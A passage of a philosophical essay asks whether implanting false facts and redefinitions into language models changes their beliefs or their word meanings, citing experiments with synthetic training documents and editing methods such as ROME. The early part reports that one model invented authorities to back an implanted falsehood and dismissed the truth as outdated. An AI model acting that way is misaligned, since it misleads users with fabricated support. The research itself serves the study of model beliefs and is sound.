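Slocum and colleagues varied the number of prompts used to generate the training texts while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. With a single prompt, the texts only paraphrased the description of the false world. More variety made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. The researchers conclude that varied documents force the model to connect the fact with its other knowledge. But varied documents also state more consequences, so the result fits the other explanation equally well. An experimenter could distinguish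 the two explanations by removing every document that mentions oven wear before training, then asking the model for the maintenance budget.

Sutradhar and Roger ran an experiment close to this one. They trained one model on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, with a special tag before each document stating its fact. Then they filled the tag with a new false fact, which no training document had covered, and counted how often the model acted on it without citing the tag. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On indirect questions and rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as one trained on documents about the new fact, except for events after its training data ends. No document had spelled out the new fact's consequences, so the model must have produced them some other way.

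The model did not always answer by inference. In one answer it invented authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated, as a storyteller might when filling in a world. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. And since the fact was in the prompt, the model's state is closer to the supposition in Cohen and colleagues' "Imagine that" prompts than to a belief it carries from one conversation to the next. When a user pushed back, it gave up the fact more easily than models trained on documents about the fact did. Additional training that penalised the model for citing the tag raised its scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

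Slocum and colleagues also tested pretence by training models on conversations in which the model was instructed that the facts were false and that it must pretend otherwise. Once they removed the instruction, the models did not believe the facts, so training on documents seems to do something other than teach a role. A warning at the top of every document that its contents were false, or that it was a fake from "Makebelievistan", hardly weakened the implants except for egregious facts. A person who read such a warning 40,000 times would not come to believe the contents, so the method doesn't persuade a model by evidence. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, though, a state can be a belief even if it began with an intervention that gave the model no reasons.

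Knowing how experimenters trained a model doesn't settle what it believes either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether document training worked is essentially the same problem as finding out what an unedited model believes. In both cases the model may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. This is a reason to compare implanted facts with ordinary ones, as Slocum and colleagues did in one experiment. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, document-trained models often gave up the implanted fact. For most kinds of fact, the unedited model gave up true facts to about the same extent when the search returned the false account.

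Other side effects look more like the result of overlearning a story. Even with the tag and the added web pages, document-trained models mentioned the topic of the implanted fact somewhat more often than the original model, as GPT-2 had overused "Rome". When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, they often brought up the fact, probably because the documents had described it as surprising. Sutradhar and Roger also found that training on documents about a single false fact weakened a model's ability to tell real things from fictional or invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river called the Ondari, which wouldn't happen to a person who changed their mind about oven temperatures. The model's scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed the same.

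## What theories of meaning say of the edited models

A model that calculates with an inverse-cube law may be wrong about gravity, or it may have begun to use the word "gravity" for something else. Which is true depends partly on what gives words their meaning, and philosophers disagree about that. Three smaller edits raise the same question about different kinds of expression. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome involves a name. One that gives Prince a new sibling involves a relation with a logical rule, because if Nicholas is Prince's sibling, Prince is his. One that defines "publisher" as "very tall building" involves a general noun and directly targets the word's meaning.

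### Roles as dispositions to infer

On the most direct version of conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning from how its user is disposed to use it. Block (1986) takes an expression's conceptual role to be its causal role in reasoning and decision making, excluding its other causes and effects. He compares this with the culinary role of herring, which includes only what connects herring with human dining.

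His example is an arrow in some internal code. The arrow means "if ... then" when it has the right effects in a sentence such as "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". A system that has this sentence will tend to write "Felix is an animal" when it adds "Felix is a cat", and "Felix is not a cat" when it adds "Felix is not an animal". To find out whether Felix is an animal, it will tend to check whether he is a cat.

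On this definition, an edit that only makes "Rome" likely after the tower's name does not change the name's meaning, because the effect plays no part in reasoning. Inferences are hard to tell from habits in a language model, which produces both by predicting the next token. Checking entailed facts helps, since an effect is a better candidate for an inference if the model also places the tower in Italy.

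Molecularists hold that a few inferences fix each word's meaning. For "Eiffel Tower", perhaps the only one is that it is a structure of some kind. ROME's search for a new value includes a loss term that preserves this inference. On this view, the name keeps its meaning, and the edit changes either a belief or a habit.

The list for "sibling" plausibly includes symmetry (if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling), and edited models often failed questions of this kind when the subject was famous. But the edit about Prince changed the meaning of "sibling" only if the model now also fails symmetry questions about control subjects.

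The list for "publisher" presumably includes issuing books or something like them. The fine-tuned LLaMA model usually gave the new definitions but classified things as before, so its words kept their old meanings. After ROME edits, LLaMA rejected many old instances of the redefined concepts and accepted few new ones, so some of those words may have lost their old meanings without gaining new ones.

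### Fodor and Lepore's objection

All these verdicts depend on a short list of inferences that constitute a word's meaning, and nobody has a principled way to choose them. Block asks whether two people mean the same thing by "tiger" if only one of them infers "dangerous" from it, and whether the answer changes if the inference is to "animal" instead.

Without such a list, one may have to count every inference as part of a word's meaning. Harman accepted this, remarking that what our words mean "depends on everything we believe" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism*). Rapaport's *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* defends a similar view for computer programs that process language, in which an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions.

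Fodor and Lepore argue in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* that if any difference in belief is a difference in meaning, two people never quite share a belief, and nobody can contradict anybody else. Nobody can change their mind either, because a sentence they reject today doesn't mean what it meant when they accepted it. The same would go for models, so "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would not conflict with what the model accepted before the edit, and no edit could change a belief.

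Fodor and Lepore think this argument fails to establish holism because it infers "all or none" from "there is no principled line". Block compares this inference to concluding that everyone is bald because no exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest. Fodor and Lepore's own objection is about compositionality, which means that the meaning of a phrase like "brown cow" depends on the meanings of its words and the grammar that joins them. Compositionality explains how people can understand phrases that are new to them.

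Inferential roles do not seem to combine in this way. Suppose a valley has 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, including ten brown cows. Nine of those ten are dangerous, and nothing else is. A random cow has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, and so does a random brown thing, but a random brown cow has a 90% chance. The first two probabilities do not determine the third. Someone who knows the valley will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" but not from "brown" or "cow" alone.

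Fodor and Lepore conclude that three popular views are inconsistent: that meaning is inferential role, that meaning is compositional, and that there is no principled distinction between analytic and synthetic. A defender of inferential roles could count only analytic inferences, so that the meaning of "brown cow" includes the inference to "animal" but not the one to "dangerous". But analytic inferences are those that hold because of what the words mean, so using them to explain meaning would be circular. Grammar guarantees the inference from "brown cow" to "brown", but not the one from "cow" to "animal". It also doesn't guarantee the inferences at issue in knowledge editing, such as from "in Rome" to "in Italy" or from "publisher" to "company".

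### Replies, tested on the edits

Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, answers that compositionality is not the real problem. In his example, if the role of "snake" includes the inference "dangerous if it rattles", the role of "rattling snake" follows from the roles of its parts. Similarly, the role of "cow" in the valley includes a 90% chance of danger given that the cow is brown. This approach suits language models, which give conditional probabilities for any continuation of any text. Block grants that it doesn't explain how people build thoughts out of parts, which needs a separate psychological theory. The approach also puts every inference into every word's role, so the question is again whether a holist can allow for changes of mind.

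One way to allow for them is to divide meaning into two factors. Narrow content is the role words play inside the head, and it can be holistic to any degree. Wide content covers what the words refer to and what would make the sentence true. If someone asserts "Toads cause warts" and later denies it, the narrow content of the words has shifted, but the person now denies the same claim about toads that they once asserted. Block uses wide content to decide whether someone has changed their mind. He solves the tiger problem the same way, since narrow content by itself is neither true nor false and so cannot be true by meaning.

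He illustrates this with a variant of Twin Earth, an imaginary planet that Hilary Putnam invented to show that two people can be alike inside and still refer to different things. In the variant, water is rare, and most of the things people call "liquids" are slippery grains. "Water is a liquid" is false there, although the inference from "water" to "liquid" is part of the role of "water". So an inference can be part of a word's role even if the corresponding sentence is not true by meaning.

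On the two-factor view, the edited GPT-2's output about the tower contradicts its earlier output about the same tower. If the model's state is a belief at all, the edit has changed that belief. This conclusion holds only if the model's words refer to things in the world.

Another reply keeps holism but replaces "same meaning" with degrees of similarity, as Bayesian decision theory replaces all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. In 1986 Block suggested a gradient with several dimensions. The fine-tuned LLaMA model shows how hard such a gradient is to apply. It classified 99% of instances as before, but at most 19% of its own definitions stayed closer to the old definitions than to the new. If classifying and defining count equally, the new roles are at most 59% similar to the old ones. If classifying gets nine tenths of the weight, they are at most 91% similar. The editing data include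 both scores but no weights, and Block concedes that nobody has made a specific proposal about the dimensions or how they relate.

A single similarity score also cannot separate learning from damage. If the tower edit spread perfectly, "Eiffel Tower" would lose its connections to France, the Seine and a weekend in Paris, so its new role would resemble the old one less than if the edit had changed only one answer. An edit that corrupted unrelated facts about the tower would lower the similarity too. Huang and colleagues found both effects in GPT-J, where edits changed most of the facts they should have changed and corrupted most of those they should have left alone.

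David Lewis proposed that a word need only fit most of the inferences that define it. Suppose three inferences define "sibling": the relation is symmetric, siblings share a parent, and nobody is their own sibling. A word that fits any two of them would still mean "sibling", so an edit that broke only symmetry would not change the word's meaning. But "older sibling" also fits two of the three, because older siblings share a parent with the younger ones and nobody is their own older sibling. Lewis's rule therefore doesn't distinguish a model that means "sibling" and makes mistakes from one that means "older sibling". Block's encyclopedia entry mentions the general risk that more than one relation may fit.

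If some inferences are more central to a word's meaning than others, the central ones should survive edits better, whichever editing method is used. The published results show little sign of this. On GPT-2 XL, ROME edits carried over less well to logical rules than to composed facts, while MEND edits carried over better to logical rules. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, two models gave "Syria" even when the sentence contained "not", a word whose inferences are as central as any. Neither result is decisive, because the benchmark's categories mix logical rules with ordinary facts, and the models may have ignored "not" before the edit too.

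Fodor and Lepore argue more generally that if analyticity is a matter of degree, so is compositionality, and then knowing the words would only let a speaker "sort of" understand a new sentence. A holist can answer that each speaker's own meanings combine exactly, and that differences of degree arise only when someone compares two speakers, or one model before and after an edit.

### Do language models escape the objection?

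Arai and Tsugawa claim that Fodor and Lepore's objection is much weaker for language models. In training, a model processes "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" by the same mechanism, and nothing marks the first as true by meaning. They take the objection to require a clean distinction between sentences that are true by meaning and those that are not. If Quine was right that there is no such distinction, they argue, the objection has little support.

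This reverses the argument. Fodor and Lepore say that inferential roles get into trouble when one gives up the analytic-synthetic distinction, and they grant for the sake of argument that Quine was right to give it up. If training erases the distinction, explaining meaning by inferential role clearly runs into this trouble in language models. Arai and Tsugawa avoid it in a different way, by holding that language is only "quasi-compositional". They can consistently give up this one of the three conflicting views, but they then have to explain how models handle new combinations of words.

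The training procedure treats every sentence alike, but that doesn't show that the trained model does too. The text contains dictionaries, and people write "by definition" and "that's just what the word means". Even without such clues, a model can learn a distinction that nobody labels. Arai and Tsugawa themselves note that models acquire grammatical categories such as names and predicates without being designed to, and that researchers find those categories afterwards. Children hear no labels either. Whether a trained model treats "bachelors are unmarried" differently from "brown cows are dangerous" therefore needs to be tested.

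### Could editing draw the line?

Editing could be used to test which inferences constitute a word's meaning. An experimenter could edit "publisher" many times, giving it different definitions by different methods, and record which inferences change after each edit, such as those from "publisher" to "issues books", "has authors" or "has an office in a large city". Inferences that always change together might constitute the word's meaning, while those that change separately would be ordinary beliefs about publishers.

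Some agreement will occur by chance. If one inference changes after a share p of the edits and another after a share q, and the two are independent, they will both change or both stay the same in a share

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of cases. With p and q both at 0.3, that is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. Agreement of 0.95 would then be a real sign that the two belong together.

Such a test would not have to bring back analyticity, because constitutive inferences can be false on Block's account. A cluster could therefore be part of a word's role without being true by meaning. Block also reports that William Lycan and Georges Rey expect empirical psychology to settle which causal links define a mental state such as pain. An editing test would similarly examine which links define a word in a language model.

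The results so far are discouraging. A word's definition and its instances are the most obvious candidates for changing together, but in ConceptEdit they did not. Fine-tuning changed the definitions but hardly any of the classifications, while ROME changed fewer definitions and many more classifications. A cluster that appears under one method but not another reflects the method, so experimenters should accept only clusters that every method produces.

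The most serious objection is that inferences may move together only because of training statistics. Qin and colleagues found that edits spread between facts with similar gradients, and gradients depend on the trained weights. Lightning and thunder often occur together in text, so an edit to one might well affect the other. Yet someone who has never heard that lightning makes a noise can still mean lightning by "lightning". Arai and Tsugawa imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in a corpus with "Apples are rainbow-colored". That would create a new cluster around "apple" in the model without changing English.

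Checking which inferences change together after an edit can also miss inferences that do seem to be part of a word's meaning. "A is the father of B" and "B is a child of A" mean nearly the same thing, but a model that learned the fact in one order may store the two sentences separately, and an edit may then change only one.

A defender of conceptual roles might reply that this is no objection, because a model's roles can come only from the statistics of its training text, as a child's come from the talk around her. But the DiCaprio edit made both a sentence and its negation more probable, so sentences can change in probability together without being linked by inference. The test should therefore also require the probabilities to change in the right direction, so that when a sentence becomes more probable, its negation becomes less probable.

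An experimenter could separate meaning from frequency by using invented words such as "dorvel" again and giving each one several defining properties and several factual ones that occur equally often in the training text. If editing one defining property changed the others, while editing a factual one did not, frequency could not explain the difference. Quine could still say that the model only holds the defining sentences more firmly, and no editing result would refute him. But if the same cluster of sentences stayed firmly held across editing methods, molecularists would have the usable list of defining sentences they now lack.

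Some advice about editing already relies on the distinction between beliefs and meanings. According to *A Philosophy of Model Editing* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), a good edit should "change epistemic content without harming ontology", which means changing the belief and leaving the worldview alone. The advice is sensible when an edit to a tower's city ruins a model's arithmetic. It doesn't help when an edit stops a model from inferring "in Italy" from "in Rome" for one building, because someone must first decide whether that inference was a belief or part of the model's concepts.

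The post also sorts edits into four types: local rewrites with methods such as ROME, shifts in a whole relation, reorganisations of the model's concepts, and changes of persona. These types mix methods with effects. For example, using ROME to redefine "publisher" is a local rewrite in its method but a reorganisation of concepts in its aim.

### Meaning as commitment

The philosopher Robert Brandom agrees that inferences give words their meaning but rejects using dispositions to identify those inferences. On his account, which Arai and Tsugawa recommend for language models, making a claim is like making a move in a game. Whoever says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome becomes committed to its being in Italy and gives up the right to say that it is in Paris. Other speakers keep score of these commitments. Meaning depends on what a speaker ought to infer, whether or not she does, and Brandom objects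 that theories of dispositions leave too little room for this distinction.

On this account, a model that fails to draw a consequence fails to honour a commitment. Its words keep their meanings, because the community of speakers sets the commitments. The tower edit leaves the model with incompatible commitments to the tower's being in Rome and its being in Paris, and a careful scorekeeper would not take the model's word for either. A model that says Nicholas is Prince's sibling is committed to Prince being Nicholas's sibling, even if it answers only "Tyka Nelson". The model that learned about Grace Stone Coates's university but did not call the new sentence true has the same fault, since for Brandom calling a sentence true commits a speaker to its content.

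Names show most clearly how Brandom's theory differs from a dispositional one. Brandom treats two names, such as "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star", as standing for the same thing when speakers are permitted to swap one for the other without making a good inference bad. An edited model might put the Eiffel Tower in Rome but the Iron Lady, a nickname for the same tower, in Paris. The model is then disposed to use the two names differently, so a dispositional theory might conclude that one of them has a new meaning. On Brandom's account, the model is wrong not to swap them.

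Whether the model is mistaken about the redefined concept depends on who has accepted the new definition. English speakers have not agreed to call tall buildings publishers, so by their standards the model is wrong when it recites this definition. If the model's users adopted the definition, the model would instead be wrong to call Victoria University Press a publisher. ConceptEdit in effect scores models as if everyone had adopted the new definition.

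Brandom's account faces an earlier difficulty, which is deciding whether a language model can make commitments at all. Arai and Tsugawa argue that human ratings work as sanctions, because they reward some outputs as correct and penalise others. That argument does not cover GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which were trained only to predict text. They also leave open whether any model uses concepts in giving reasons, as Brandom requires, or only responds to stimuli. If a model only responds to stimuli, the edits change its verbal habits but not its meanings or beliefs.

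On Brandom's account, a pattern of failures alone also cannot establish a new meaning, because every failure counts as a breach. At some point people stop treating a speaker as making claims, as they did with Mrs T, but Brandom does not specify how many breaches this takes. Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, describe his project as an attempt to explain saying and believing through a kind of practical ability. If so, a model that lacks nearly all the practical ability involved in using a word should not count as using it.

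### Reference through history

For Kripke and Putnam, what a word refers to depends on its history and on the community that uses it, so a speaker can be badly wrong about a thing and still refer to it. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his words "elm" and "beech" still referred to different trees because other people could tell them apart. He also argued that if pencils turned out to be living organisms, they would still be pencils, and everyone would have been wrong about them.

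After the Eiffel Tower edit, the name still refers to the tower in Paris, as Kripke's view of names implies. "Sibling" still refers to the relation English speakers use it for, so a model that denies that this relation is symmetric is wrong about siblings. "Publisher" still refers to publishers, so the new definition is a false claim about them, like the claim that pencils are organisms.

Fodor's own theory, which ties a word's meaning to its causes, is harder to apply because a language model never perceives a tower. But we can ask which text causes the model to produce a word. After the edit, prompts about the sights of Paris still caused GPT-2 to name the Eiffel Tower, and prompts about Rome caused it to name the Colosseum, so the tower's name was still causally tied to Paris. Since the theory is atomist, no edit to "Rome" could change what any other word means.

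All this assumes that a model's words refer to anything. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that they can, because the words a model learns from have a history. People used "Eiffel Tower" for the tower, and the model may inherit that reference, as a reader who has never visited Paris does. Havlík reports a related argument by Anders Søgaard that understanding does not require awareness and that models can in principle acquire reference as well as inference, though with more difficulty. Søgaard still thinks pointing at things is a crucial part of language that models lack.

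Putnam was sceptical about such cases. He imagined a machine that could talk about apples but not perceive them, and he denied that its words referred to apples, since it would keep talking the same way even if apples stopped existing. A connection only through the machine's makers seemed too weak to him. Arai and Tsugawa similarly argue that a model is open to the world only through people who can distort its data at will, as in their example of the rainbow-coloured apples.

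The example can also support the other side. A reader who had seen only that altered text would have a false belief about apples, which is possible only if her word "apple" referred to them. Unlike GPT-2, though, she could go and look at an apple. If Putnam is right that this ability matters for reference, the names in GPT-2 had no reference for the edit to change. If inheriting a name's use from other speakers is enough, as it seems to be for names like "Plato", then the edited sentence is about the tower and is false.

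Words sometimes acquire new referents by mistake. In an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and Europeans misapplied it to the island until that became the standard usage. Similarly, an edit could give "Eiffel Tower" a new referent only if people started using the name for a structure in Rome, perhaps after reading the model's output.

### The verdicts compared

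The table shows what each theory implies about the three edits and a finding that would reverse that conclusion. For the redefined concept, the table uses the fine-tuned LLaMA model, which gave the new definitions but classified things as before. The rows on commitment and reference assume that language models can make commitments and refer to things. The two-factor view's conclusions about belief change come from the rows on reference.

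| Theory | Edit | Verdict | Finding that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few inferences fix meaning | Eiffel Tower | Same meaning, with a new belief or habit | The model stops treating the tower as a structure |
| A few inferences fix meaning | New sibling | Same meaning, if symmetry still holds for unedited people | Symmetry held for unedited people before the edit and fails after it |
| A few inferences fix meaning | Redefined concept | Same meaning, with a new recited definition | The model rejects old instances and accepts new ones |
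| Meaning is a matter of degree | Eiffel Tower | Very similar meaning | Most other facts linked to the name change too |
| Meaning is a matter of degree | New sibling | Almost identical meaning | Several rules for "sibling" fail for many people |
| Meaning is a matter of degree | Redefined concept | Similar in classifying, different in defining | An independent reason to give definitions most of the weight |
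| Strict holism | All three | Every word changes its meaning | A principled line around constitutive inferences |
| Brandom's commitments | Eiffel Tower | Same meaning, with incompatible commitments | The model's users treat the name as naming something in Rome |
| Brandom's commitments | New sibling | Same meaning, with a commitment not honoured | Speakers stop holding one another to symmetry |
| Brandom's commitments | Redefined concept | Same meaning, with a mistaken definition | The model's users adopt the definition and correct the model by it |
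| Reference through history | Eiffel Tower | Same tower, and a false sentence about it | A community starts to use the name for something in Rome |
| Reference through history | New sibling | Same relation, with mistakes about it | The training text used "sibling" for another relation |
| Reference through history | Redefined concept | Same things, and a false claim about them | Speakers start calling tall buildings publishers, and the model learns the word from them |
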